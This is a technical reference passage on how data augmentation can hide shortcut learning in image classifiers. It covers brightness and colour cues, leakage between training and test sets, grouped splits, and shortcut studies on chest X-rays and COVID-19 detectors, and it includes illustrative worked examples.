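Stronger colour augmentation raised accuracy in SimCLR, a method Chen and colleagues introduced for training an encoder without labels. The network learns to match two altered crops of the same picture among crops of many other pictures. The accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the encoder's features then measures how useful those features are for recognising objects.

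Two crops of one picture usually contain similar colours, and Chen and colleagues found that the histograms of pixel values were enough to tell pictures apart. A network could therefore match the crops without learning anything about objects. Randomly changing the colours of each crop makes this shortcut unreliable. Increasing the strength of the changes from one eighth to full raised SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6 to 63.2 percent. The same increase lowered accuracy from 77.0 to 75.7 percent for an ordinary ResNet50 trained with labels.

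The results differ because SimCLR is tested on a different task from the one it is trained on. A histogram can identify a particular picture but doesn't help much in telling which of 1,000 kinds of object the picture contains, so relying on histograms lowers the test score. But a classifier with a brightness shortcut scores higher on a random-split test when it relies on brightness.

The evidence that SimCLR used histograms is indirect. Chen and colleagues offered this as a conjecture, supported by the histograms and the gain from colour changes. They also found that networks trained with only one kind of alteration could match the crops almost perfectly but still learned poor features.

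Later work on DINOv2 suggests that colour changes also help by making the training pictures more varied. Moutakanni and colleagues applied the same random colour changes to every crop of a picture. This gave the network more varied pictures during training but left a colour shortcut available, because the crops' colours still matched. Accuracy was only 1.3 points lower than with separate changes for each crop when they trained on ImageNet, and 0.4 points lower with 142 million pictures. They conclude that this variety is the main benefit of augmentation. DINOv2 also learns to fill in hidden parts of pictures, so the result doesn't rule out a colour shortcut in SimCLR.

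Moutakanni and colleagues trained DINOv2 on 142 million pictures. It reached 83.4 percent accuracy on ImageNet with only cropping and hidden patches, and 84.4 percent with all the usual augmentations. They also trained it on the larger version of ImageNet and tested its features on four chest X-ray datasets. Leaving out the colour changes and blur raised the AUROC on all four, by 0.5 to 1.2 points. This would make sense if shades of grey in X-rays carry diagnostic information, but the differences are small and the experiment didn't test brightness separately.

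## How augmentation can conceal a shortcut

A network trained with brightness augmentation can do as well on a random-split test as one trained without it and still depend on how its pictures were lit. The augmentation may have been too weak, the network may use some other effect of the lighting, or a mistake in the procedure may have made the test too easy. Developers can look for signs of most of these problems. All figures in the running example were made up for this reference as an illustration.

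### Changes too weak to remove the cue

In the running example, mean brightness has a spread of 0.10 within each class. Multiplying each picture's brightness by a random factor between 0.85 and 1.15 lowers the class gap, measured relative to the spread, only from 1 to 0.91. The accuracy of a brightness rule falls from 69.1 to 67.6 percent.

The network that uses both shape and brightness would keep 84 percent of its weight on brightness. At a site that lights both classes alike, it would be right 64.9 percent of the time, hardly better than without augmentation and well below the 69.1 percent that shape alone gives. It would lose less than 0.1 points on a random-split test, so a developer could easily conclude that brightness never mattered, but a brightness sweep would reveal the problem.

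To reduce the class gap from 1 to a smaller value g, the developer has to add random shifts with a spread of

σ = 0.10 × √(1/g² − 1).

A gap of 0.5 requires a spread of 0.17, and a gap of 0.2 requires a spread of 0.49. With a spread of 0.49, shifts of one spread in either direction cover 0.98, nearly the whole pixel range, and brightness alone still gives 54.0 percent accuracy.

Software defaults are much milder. Roboflow's *Brightness Augmentation*, a help page from a company that makes tools for preparing image collections, lists a default maximum change of 15 percent and a warning for settings of 26 percent or more. The tool adds the same value to every pixel. If the percentages refer to the full pixel range and all shifts up to the maximum are equally likely, a brightness rule would be right about 64 percent of the time at the default and 60 percent at the warning level. These settings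 are reasonable for their purpose, which is to prepare a network for ordinary changes in lighting.

Leaving some training pictures unaltered also preserves the brightness cue. If half of the pictures get shifts with a spread of 0.49 and the other half get none, a brightness rule is right on 61.6 percent of all the pictures. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) likewise found in simulations that a simple linear classifier kept some weight on a shortcut when only half of the training examples had it randomised. Leaving some pictures unaltered is common practice. For example, *Vision normalizing flows for the probability-informed detection of banana diseases* (2026) describes keeping at least one unmodified copy of every training picture to preserve performance on ordinary pictures.

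### Traces left by saturated pixels

Shifts with a spread of 0.49 saturate many pixels. If every picture in the example were a uniform grey, 32 percent would come out completely black or completely white. Of the completely white ones, 58 percent would come from the light class, so the share of saturated pixels also becomes a cue to the class.

Pixels that the camera had already saturated can reveal much more. Suppose every picture includes a white card with black print on it, and the camera records the card as 1 and the print as 0. Adding b to every pixel moves the print and the mean by the same amount, so the difference between them is still the original mean brightness m:

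(m + b) − (0 + b) = m.

This works for any lightening that leaves the other pixels below the limit. After darkening, the network can use the white card instead, because the card stays 1 − m above the mean. A network that compares the mean with the card or the print can therefore recover the original brightness of most pictures, however the developer shifts them.

Such a network would also pass a brightness sweep, because the sweep shifts the card, the print and the mean together. But its answers would change under a stronger lamp, which would lighten the beetle and the cloth while the card stayed at 1 and the print at 0. Developers can check for this by running the statistics-only classifier on the augmented pictures, with the lightest and darkest values as well as the mean as inputs. If it does much better than the formula for the chosen shifts predicts, the pictures still contain a trace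 of the original lighting. A more direct test is to photograph the same objects under two lamps.

### Other cues that take over

Two recording sessions rarely differ only in brightness. A stronger lamp also raises contrast and may have a different tint, and the developer may have used a different background cloth. Additive brightness augmentation leaves all of these differences in place.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, studied images that contain several shortcuts at once. They built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting cars onto backgrounds and adding a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside each car. The task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the second object each matched the type of car 95 percent of the time. An ordinary ResNet50 was 97.6 percent accurate on images with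 the same mix of cues as the training set. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when one or both cues pointed to the wrong type.

| Training | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| AugMix | 10.3 | 12.1 | 70.2 |
| GroupDRO, background labels only | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO, object labels only | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

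CutMix pastes part of one training picture into another, and AugMix blends several altered versions of the same picture. GroupDRO gives extra weight to the group of training pictures with the highest error, so it needs labels showing which pictures contain a misleading cue. When the labels covered only one cue, the network became much less accurate on pictures where the other cue was misleading.

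Li and colleagues also studied shortcuts in ImageNet itself, where many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. When they put a similar watermark on every test picture, the accuracy of a ResNet50 fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent. They then retrained the last layer of the network with augmentations aimed at other shortcuts. The watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points with ordinary training and by 36 points with augmentation that changed textures or backgrounds.

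The ImageNet result is much weaker evidence of substitution than the UrbanCars result. The test set has 50 pictures per class, so the difference between 30 and 36 points comes from three pictures of cartons. Across all classes, the loss from the watermark barely changed, from 25.4 points to 25.9 with texture augmentation and 25.0 with background augmentation. None of these experiments tested average brightness.

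#### Why removing one cue can hurt

Li and colleagues describe this pattern as a growing reliance on the remaining shortcuts. Alavi instead attributes it to the loss of the removed cue, with the network giving the remaining cues the same weight as before.

In Alavi's model, a cue that is right with probability ρ adds ln(ρ / (1 − ρ)) to the score of the correct class when it is right and subtracts the same amount when it is wrong. In an invented example, shape is right 90 percent of the time, tint 95 percent and brightness 80 percent, so they add or subtract 2.20, 2.94 and 1.39. The table gives the total score for pictures where shape is right, and a positive total means a correct answer.

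| Picture | All three cues | Brightness removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tint misleading, brightness helpful | +0.64 | −0.75 |
| Tint and brightness misleading | −2.13 | −0.75 |

Removing brightness turns a correct answer into a wrong one on pictures where only the tint is misleading, although the weight on tint hasn't changed. The worst score still improves, from −2.13 to −0.75. Alavi proves that, in the model, accuracy on the worst group never falls as developers randomise more shortcuts, though accuracy on other groups can.

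Alavi then tested the model on pictures of cats and dogs with four planted cues, one of them a colour tint, each matching the correct label 95 percent of the time. An ordinary ResNet-18 correctly classified 99.2 percent of pictures with the same mixture of cues, but none in the worst group. Randomising all four cues in training raised accuracy on the worst group to 70.9 percent. When Alavi randomised a helpful cue and left a misleading one in place, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 percentage points. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6 percent were in the predicted direction.

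One prediction was wrong. Randomising a helpful cue should not affect a group once all its misleading cues have been randomised, but it lowered accuracy by 8.5 points. Alavi attributes the drop to pictures whose shape the network misidentified, which it had classified correctly only because of the helpful cue.

The pattern is milder in a pretrained network. Alavi fine-tuned a ResNet50 on photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 percent on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 93.4 percent.

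Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, add that the strength of each shortcut matters. Networks they trained on pictures with informative backgrounds did worst when the background became misleading, while those that had learned from watermarks did better. Networks trained with both cues fell in between. They infer that removing a weak shortcut could make a network rely more on a strong one, although this experiment added cues rather than removing them. If they are right, removing a weak brightness cue could do harm when the background is a strong cue.

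A test that counts changed labels can also miss shortcuts when a network uses several at once. With eight planted cues, changing one rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven together had more influence on it. In three of five training runs, the test detected none of the eight. Measuring changes in the network's score revealed them all, which is another reason to record scores as well as labels in a swap test. Developers should also repeat the test for contrast, tint and background.

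#### Colour jitter and pose

Augmentation can also shift a network's errors to a factor that seems unrelated to lighting. For *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023), trained annotators compared each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures with three typical pictures of its class and marked how it differed, for example in pose, colour or lighting. The researchers then divided a network's error rate on each kind of picture by its overall error rate. A ratio above 1 means that the network misclassifies that kind more often than average.

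ResNet50 networks were trained with increasingly strong colour jitter, which randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The ratio fell for unusually dark or unusually coloured pictures, but rose for pictures with an unusual pose.

The effect on pose is small, with ratios between about 0.78 and 0.82, so pictures with unusual poses remained easier than average. The ratio would also rise if the network made fewer mistakes on dark pictures and just as many on unusual poses. The result is a good reason to check other kinds of error after adding brightness augmentation, but it doesn't show that the networks began using pose as a shortcut.

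### Choosing augmentation by random-split accuracy

Developers usually try several augmentation settings and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy. If the validation images come from a random split, they will reject brightness augmentation precisely when a brightness shortcut improves accuracy on the collection.

The following table extends the two-cue example by varying the class gap in brightness while keeping the class gap in shape at 1. The last two columns compare a network that ignores brightness with one that gives brightness the best weight for the training pictures.

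| Brightness gap | Loss on a random split from ignoring brightness | Gain where both classes are lit alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 points | 1.9 points |
| 1 | 6.9 points | 5.3 points |
| 2 | 17.7 points | 10.3 points |
| 3 | 25.2 points | 12.9 points |

A network that ignores the brightness shortcut scores higher at a new site than one that relies on it, but lower on the random split. Both differences grow as the shortcut gets stronger.

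Automatic policy search, such as AutoAugment, has the same problem. It tries many combinations of augmentations and keeps those with the best validation accuracy. On the example collection, a search with enough validation pictures would set brightness augmentation to zero, while a search with few might choose a weak setting by luck. If a search switches off brightness changes but keeps flips and crops, that is a warning sign of a brightness shortcut, though the cause could also be clipping or a real difference in brightness between the objects. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also found that networks trained with AutoAugment, CutMix and similar methods showed no significant improvement on individual kinds of difficult picture.

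In *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020) propose a way to choose augmentations when the training pictures come from at least two sources. For each augmentation, they train a network to predict which source a picture came from, then select the augmentation that makes this prediction least accurate. They reason that an augmentation that hides the source also weakens any shortcut that comes from it.

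The test used handwritten digits labelled as below 5 or not, with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. The digit's colour matched its label in 80 percent of the pictures from one training source and 90 percent from the other, but in only 10 percent of the test pictures. The method selected random changes of hue and small shifts in position.

| Training | Accuracy on the training sources | Accuracy with colour reversed |
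|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Selected augmentations | 72.1% | 74.1% |

The selected augmentations raised accuracy by 57 points when the link between colour and label was reversed, but lowered it by 15 points on pictures like the training data. Testing only on pictures like the training data would therefore make the augmentations look like a mistake.

Ilse and colleagues also tested their method on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. It selected changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. When they trained on three of the styles and tested on the fourth, these augmentations raised average accuracy from 67.1 to 74.9 percent. Using every augmentation on their list at once lowered it to 58.8 percent, so adding more kinds of augmentation does not remove the need to choose suitable ones.

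The method fails if each class comes from a single source. Predicting the source is then the same task as predicting the class, so the method would select whichever augmentation best hides the objects. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually can't verify whether an augmentation covers every cue from the source.

### Augmenting the classes differently

Developers often balance the classes by adding altered copies of images from the rarer one. The classifier can then use the alterations as a cue for that class, as in the earlier example of shifting the brightness of only one class.

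Suppose a collection has 300 pictures of a common beetle and 30 of a rare one. To balance the classes, the developer adds nine altered copies of each rare picture and leaves the common class unaltered. If the alterations leave visible traces, such as saturated pixels, the rule "altered means rare" correctly classifies 90 percent of the rare class and all of the common class, or 95 percent overall. On unaltered test pictures, this rule would label every beetle as common. High training accuracy on the rare class combined with many missed rare beetles in the test is therefore a warning sign, although ordinary overfitting could also cause it.

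The banana disease study augmented its smaller classes in particular, partly by changing the pictures' colours. It processed every class in the same way, which reduces the risk. But if a small class gets more copies of each picture, unmodified pictures can make up a smaller share of that class.

Someone else may have augmented the pictures before the developer downloaded them. Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, audited a widely used public collection of 7,200 brain scans, divided into three types of tumour and no tumour. They found 203 files with "aug" in their names, all in the class for one tumour type, meningioma. These files made up 7 percent of the meningioma pictures in the training set and 26 percent in the test set. A network that had learned to detect the alterations could classify up to a quarter of the meningioma test pictures correctly without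 recognising a tumour. A developer can find a pattern like this by tabulating file names by class.

Synthetic pictures can cause an extreme version of the problem. In *Synthetic Simplicity*, Babu, Sathish and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 to tell two views of the heart apart in ultrasound pictures, with 400 pictures per class. When all pictures of one view were real and all pictures of the other were synthetic, the network did well on test pictures with the same pairing, but its accuracy was close to zero when they reversed the pairing. When each class had about equal numbers of real and synthetic pictures, accuracy was similar for both kinds. *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?* (2026) warns that a classifier may learn signs of a picture's source instead of signs of a tumour, and that the risk grows with the share of synthetic pictures.

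The safest way to balance the classes is to show the network pictures from the rarer classes more often and apply the same random alterations to every class. If a collection already mixes altered and unaltered pictures, a developer can train a simple classifier to tell them apart, then compare how often it detects alterations in each class.

### Averaging over brightened copies

Some developers also use augmentation at test time. They make several lighter and darker copies of each test picture, run the network on all of them and average the predicted probabilities. Averaging can make a network look less sensitive to brightness without changing any of its answers.

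In the running example, the best brightness-only rule gives a picture with a mean brightness of 0.50 a 50 percent chance of belonging to the light class. Lightening the picture to 0.55 raises this chance to 62.2 percent, but only to 57.5 percent if the developer averages over all shifts of up to 0.30 in either direction.

The averaged probability rises more gradually with brightness, but it still crosses 50 percent at a brightness of 0.50. Every picture therefore gets the same label as before, and accuracy doesn't change at any site.

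If the network regularly gives one label to the lighter copies of a picture and the other label to the darker copies, it is using brightness. Developers should record the answer for each copy before averaging, and run the sweep and swap tests on single pictures.

### Copies on both sides of the split

If a developer augments the images before splitting them, altered copies of the same picture will end up in both the training set and the test set. The network can then classify test images correctly by recognising pictures it was trained on.

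Training on light and dark copies of the same images can hide a brightness shortcut when those images are later used to test the network at different brightness levels. If the network has trained on such copies of a beetle, it may have memorised that beetle and label it correctly at any brightness. It would seem robust on this test but could still use brightness to classify a beetle it had never seen.

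Ameen, Badary and colleagues (2023), in *Which data subset should be augmented for deep learning?*, compared 11 ways of combining augmentation with splitting. They used 11,759 microscope photographs of bladder tissue and eight versions of each, made by flipping and rotating. Augmenting before setting aside the test pictures gave overoptimistic results. Test performance was best when they set aside the test pictures first, augmented the rest, and only then divided those into training and validation pictures. This inflated validation accuracy, but Ameen and colleagues judged that the validation pictures still worked for deciding when to stop training, which was their purpose in the study. If validation scores are instead used to choose between augmentations, the inflation could favour the setting that makes memorising easiest.

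The inflation can be large in small collections. *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening* (2026) describes an experiment with text, facial behaviour and speech, in which augmentation blends two people's data into a new example. Including test participants in the blending raised the macro-F1 score, an average of how well the classifier identifies each class, by 27 to 33 points.

Publishers sometimes fail to remove copies. The curator of the brain scan collection had announced that the release contained no duplicates and no overlap between training and test pictures. Duong and colleagues found that 1,269 of the 1,600 test pictures, or 79 percent, had a copy in the training set, including mirrored and rotated copies that their first check had missed. A network that memorised the training pictures and classified the other test pictures with the brightness rule, which is 69.1 percent accurate,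 would therefore score about 94 percent.

Duong and colleagues' earlier evaluation had separated only the copies found by the first check. When they grouped the pictures by patient and kept the newly found copies together, accuracy fell by 3 to 8 points.

*RIDGE*, a checklist for studies that outline structures in medical images, tells researchers to augment only after splitting the data. The banana disease study follows this rule and keeps every altered copy in the same set as its original. If someone else prepared the collection, developers can look for copies by standardising each picture's brightness and contrast, then comparing small versions of all the pictures in every rotation and reflection. They can then measure accuracy separately on test pictures that have no copy in the training set.

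## Testing on recording conditions absent from training

If a developer photographs most of the pale beetles on Monday under a strong lamp and most of the dark ones on Tuesday under a weak lamp, a random split will put pictures from both days in the training and test sets. A network that only distinguishes the two lamps will then pass the test. To detect this shortcut, the developer needs test pictures whose lighting is unusual for their label. The easiest option is to look for them among the existing test pictures. Holding out whole sessions, cameras or sites takes more planning, and photographing every class under every lamp takes the most work.

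### Re-scoring the existing test images

In the first worked example, about 31 percent of the pictures are either light-class pictures darker than the brightness midpoint of 0.50 or dark-class pictures lighter than it. A developer with 60 test pictures therefore already has about 18 in which brightness conflicts with the label, and can score them separately without collecting new pictures or retraining the classifier.

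The table shows the expected accuracy on each group for the networks in the earlier two-cue calculation. The figures are an illustration created for this reference.

| Network | Brightness agrees with label | Brightness conflicts with label | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness only | 100% | 0% | 69% |
| Both cues, ordinary training | 90% | 46% | 76% |
| Both cues, brightness augmentation | 76% | 64% | 72% |
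| Shape only | 69% | 69% | 69% |

The ordinary network has the best overall score but does worse than guessing on the conflict pictures. With 60 test pictures, the difference between its scores on the two groups would have a 95 percent interval of about plus or minus 25 points, narrow enough to detect a 44-point difference. The augmented network's 11-point difference would be too small to detect with that many pictures, and detecting it with 80 percent probability would take about 630.

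Cross-validation makes better use of a small collection because it tests on every picture once. A collection of 300 would then provide about 93 conflict pictures. Stronger shortcuts leave fewer conflict pictures. With a class gap of 2, only about 10 of 60 test pictures are in conflict, and with a gap of 4, only one or two are.

Conflict pictures can also be harder for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. A shadow across half of a light beetle may make it look dark and also hide its shape. A useful control is a second network trained and tested on pictures with standardised brightness. If this network does equally badly on the same pictures, the pictures are probably just difficult.

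In *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024) built a benchmark from conflict pictures. A few-shot classifier trains on a large set of classes, then learns new ones from a few pictures each, here one or five. A captioning model described each picture, and the nouns and adjectives in its captions, such as "water" or "green", served as attributes. In each task, the training pictures of a class shared an attribute that its test pictures lacked. Where possible, the test pictures had an attribute that went with another class in training.

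They compared ten methods on thousands of five-class tasks and recorded the accuracy on the worst class in each task. With five training pictures per class, the worst-class accuracy of ProtoNet, which picks the class whose average features are closest to the picture's, fell from 52.0 percent on random tasks to 32.1 percent on the constructed ones. The average fall across the ten methods on the same collection was 15 points. It was only 5 points when the test pictures lacked their class's attribute, and 13 points when they were also chosen for carrying another class's attribute. The brightness edits also revealed more when the cue was misleading than when it was missing.

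Accuracy usually fell more with five training pictures per class than with one. Zheng and colleagues explain that a single picture is weak evidence of a correlation. However, ProtoNet's accuracy was higher to begin with when it had five pictures. It lost 38 percent of that accuracy, compared with 36 percent with one picture, so the result doesn't show that more training pictures made it depend more on the correlation.

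The benchmark changed both the training and test pictures and had no control classifier that ignored the attributes, so unusual pictures may account for part of the fall in accuracy. The attributes included colours but not average brightness. The methods ranked almost the same on random and constructed tasks (rank correlations of 0.90 to 1.00), so the benchmark is more useful for measuring how much accuracy a method loses than for choosing a method.

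### Holding out a session, camera or site

A grouped split puts all the pictures from a session in the same set, either training or test. The developer trains on all sessions but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until every session has been the test set. The same procedure works for cameras and sites. File dates and stored camera settings can help reconstruct the groups if nobody recorded them.

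Each group of photographs should contain every class. If all the light beetles were photographed on Monday, holding out Monday's photographs leaves no light beetles to train on, and the developer needs new photographs. The photographs used to choose training settings should also come from sessions outside the training set, because choosing by accuracy on a random split favours settings that make the model rely on brightness.

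Accuracy can fall under a held-out condition for more than one reason, and *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) illustrates two of them with hair colour. A network trained only on people with black hair became less confident about people with grey hair. When hair colour matched gender in training and the test reversed that pairing, the network's answers reversed too. The corresponding cases for brightness are a lamp unfamiliar to the network and a lamp the network associates with the wrong class.

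A study with small training sets shows that unfamiliar equipment can have a large effect. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) further trained a pretrained network to detect COVID-19, using 300 chest X-rays from one model of Fujifilm machine in one hospital. They tested it on four sets of 94 X-rays. Each set had equal numbers of COVID-19 and control X-rays, so the machine couldn't indicate the diagnosis.

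| Test set | Fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same hospital, same model of machine | – |
| Second hospital, same model of machine | 0.098 |
| Second hospital, Carestream machine | 0.189 |
| Second hospital, General Electric machine | 0.335, to the level of guessing |

The Carestream and Fujifilm machines process images differently, but both convert X-ray exposure to pixel values on a logarithmic scale. The General Electric machine uses a linear scale, which changes the shades of grey much as a different tone curve would. Menéndez Fernández-Miranda and colleagues conclude that this conversion matters most. This is plausible, but they tested only one model of General Electric machine, and it may differ from the others in more than its scale.

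All 300 training pictures came from the same model of machine, so the network could not learn a link between machine and diagnosis. If accuracy fell to chance at a new site, a developer might easily blame a shortcut, but unfamiliar shades of grey could produce the same result.

### Photographing every class under every lamp

A crossed design can distinguish these causes. With two species and two lamps, the developer photographs each species under each lamp and computes accuracy for all four combinations. Suppose brightness depends only on the lamp, averaging 0.55 under the strong one and 0.45 under the weak one. The ordinary two-cue network would be right 76 percent of the time when a species has its usual lamp and 50 percent when the lamps are swapped. A network that uses only shape would be right 69 percent of the time in all four combinations.

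With a brightness shortcut, the strong lamp raises accuracy for one species and lowers it for the other, as in a brightness sweep. A lamp that only makes the pictures harder to read usually lowers accuracy for both.

The same photographs show whether the beetle species themselves differ in brightness. If they do, the difference will remain when the developer compares them under one lamp at a time.

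It is best to photograph each beetle under both lamps before moving to the next one. If the developer photographs a whole tray under one lamp and then switches lamps, the background, focus or camera position may also change. As with altered copies of a picture, photographs of the same beetle should not appear in both the training and test sets.

### How much a few images can show

The earlier variance formula, p(1 − p) / n, gives a 95 percent interval of about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) either side of the measured accuracy p for n independent test pictures. At 75 percent accuracy, the interval is about 13 points either way with 40 pictures and 6 points with 200. The formula is unreliable for very small groups. For example, it gives an interval of zero width if a network is right on all 18 conflict pictures. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, has a lower limit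 of 81 percent in that case.

Pictures from one session aren't independent, because they share a lamp, a background and often a photographer. Suppose that a network's true accuracy averages 75 percent but varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 10 points. For n pictures spread evenly over k sessions, the variance of the measured accuracy is

0.10² / k + (0.75 × 0.25 − 0.10²) / n.

By this reference's calculation, 200 pictures from two sessions are then as informative as 32 independent pictures. Taking 400 pictures in the same two sessions raises the equivalent number only to 34, while spreading the original 200 over ten sessions raises it to 99.

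The developer has to estimate how much accuracy varies between sessions from the sessions available. For this estimate, 200 pictures from two sessions are closer to two observations than to 200. If accuracy is 70 percent in one session and 80 percent in the other, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for the mean extends 64 points either side of 75. With six sessions and the same standard deviation, it would extend about 7 points either side of the mean.

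#### Comparing two networks on the same images

Testing two networks on the same pictures cancels some of the random variation. McNemar's test uses this by counting only the pictures on which exactly one network is right. If the networks were equally accurate, each would be equally likely to be the one that is right on any of these pictures.

Augmentation raises the two-cue networks' accuracy by 5 points at a site that lights both classes alike. With 200 test pictures, only the augmented network would be right on about 23, and only the ordinary network on about 13. If the two networks were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 13 percent of the time, so the result wouldn't be significant. Testing both networks on the same pictures narrows the confidence interval for the difference from ±9 points to ±6, but detecting the improvement with 80 percent probability would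 still take about 550 pictures.

Pairing doesn't make pictures from the same session independent. So with several sessions, the developer should compute the difference between the networks within each session and treat each session as one observation.

### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Medical researchers have run some of the largest tests of this kind. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They fine-tuned a pretrained convolutional network on NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays and kept all the Indiana X-rays for testing. They also tested it on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai patients who were not in the training data.

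| Test set | AUROC for pneumonia |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The pooled score of 0.931 is misleadingly high. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2 percent of the NIH ones, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank most pairs of patients correctly. Sorting patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. The Indiana score of 0.815 is slightly higher than the score within either training hospital, so the fall from 0.931 doesn't show a failure at the new hospitals. A developer could have discovered the problem without the Indiana X-rays by scoring each training hospital separately.

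Zech and colleagues then varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, with pneumonia in 5 percent of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network's AUROC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 percent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 percent at NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on the pooled test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

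This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a cue, because the groups differed only in how the cases were distributed between hospitals. It is less certain that this lowered performance in Indiana, because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the intervals around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. But all four networks trained on unequal rates scored lower in Indiana than the one trained on equal rates.

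A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95 percent of NIH X-rays and 99.98 percent of Mount Sinai X-rays. It also told two Mount Sinai departments apart without error. When the researchers inspected the images by hand, they found that the emergency department's machines stored X-rays with the greys inverted, so that air appeared white. Pneumonia was present in 32.8 percent of portable X-rays from the emergency department and 41.1 percent of those from the wards. Average brightness could therefore have served as a weak cue to pneumonia within a single hospital, although the researchers didn't test whether the pneumonia network used it.

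#### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups trained detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources matched the label perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this set-up. Its first dataset combined 408 positive X-rays, mostly from figures in scientific publications, with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The second took both classes from the Valencia region of Spain, but still from two separate collections.

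Each network was trained on one dataset and tested on both, with all X-rays of a patient kept in the same part of the split. AUROC fell from 0.992 on the training dataset to 0.76 on the other, and from 0.995 to 0.70 in the opposite direction. Using sources from a single region didn't prevent these drops.

DeGrave and colleagues also checked other explanations. Simpler networks showed the same fall. The fall also appeared when they counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling rules is an unlikely cause. When they took a positive and a negative X-ray and swapped the letters marking the left or right side of the body, the network's scores changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

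Later work examined whether global properties of the pictures could have served as shortcuts. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, randomly divided 46,894 normal X-rays into two classes and altered the contrast or sharpness of one class, so that a network trained on them could learn only the alteration. They then tested the network on X-rays of COVID-19 patients and others from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where both groups came from the same hospitals and months. The network couldn't separate the groups until the researchers added the alteration to one of them, after which it separated them perfectly.

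They applied these detectors to COVIDx, a public collection from the group behind one of the early COVID-19 networks. The contrast detector separated positive from negative X-rays with an AUROC of 0.81, and the sharpness detector with an AUROC of 0.84. On three collections that medical specialists had assembled, the AUROCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. One was a Spanish collection closely related to the source of DeGrave's positive X-rays, but its negatives came from the same hospitals as its positives. This suggests that combining sources created much of the difference, though the detectors measured only contrast and sharpness.

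Zhang and colleagues also trained ordinary COVID-19 networks on the two large collections.

| Training collection | AUROC, same collection | AUROC, three other collections |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57–0.61 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75–0.79 |

A developer who compared only the scores within each collection would have chosen the worse network. The comparison doesn't show that contrast and sharpness were the cause, because COVIDx differs from the Henry Ford X-rays in other ways too. The method would adapt easily to brightness. The detector could be the network described earlier, which was trained on shuffled labels with one class lightened.

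Performance can fall even when the test images come from the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) report in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* that a COVID-19 network had an AUROC of 0.76 on one set of X-rays and 0.67 on another from the same institution, collected over a partly later period. Pictures from a later month are therefore a sensible held-out condition for a classifier that will stay in one laboratory.

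### When the new condition has the same shortcut

The main objection to these tests is that a new site may have the same link between cue and label. If a second laboratory photographs light beetles in the morning and dark ones in the evening, as the first did, a network that relies on brightness will still classify them well. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both of their datasets. Some of the remaining accuracy on the outside X-rays could therefore have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues warn that external testing alone may be insufficient.

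*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a test with three groups of coloured digits. Colour has the same relationship to the label in two of the groups, and the relationship is reversed in the third. Standard methods remained accurate on the first two groups but did poorly on the reversed one. Testing only on a new group with the usual relationship would not have revealed the problem.

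Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, found a similar effect with cues that occur naturally in photographs. They extended the earlier frequency test to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, again keeping only about 5 percent of the frequencies. If the network still recognised a class often enough, they counted that class as having a frequency shortcut. These frequencies mostly correspond to textures.

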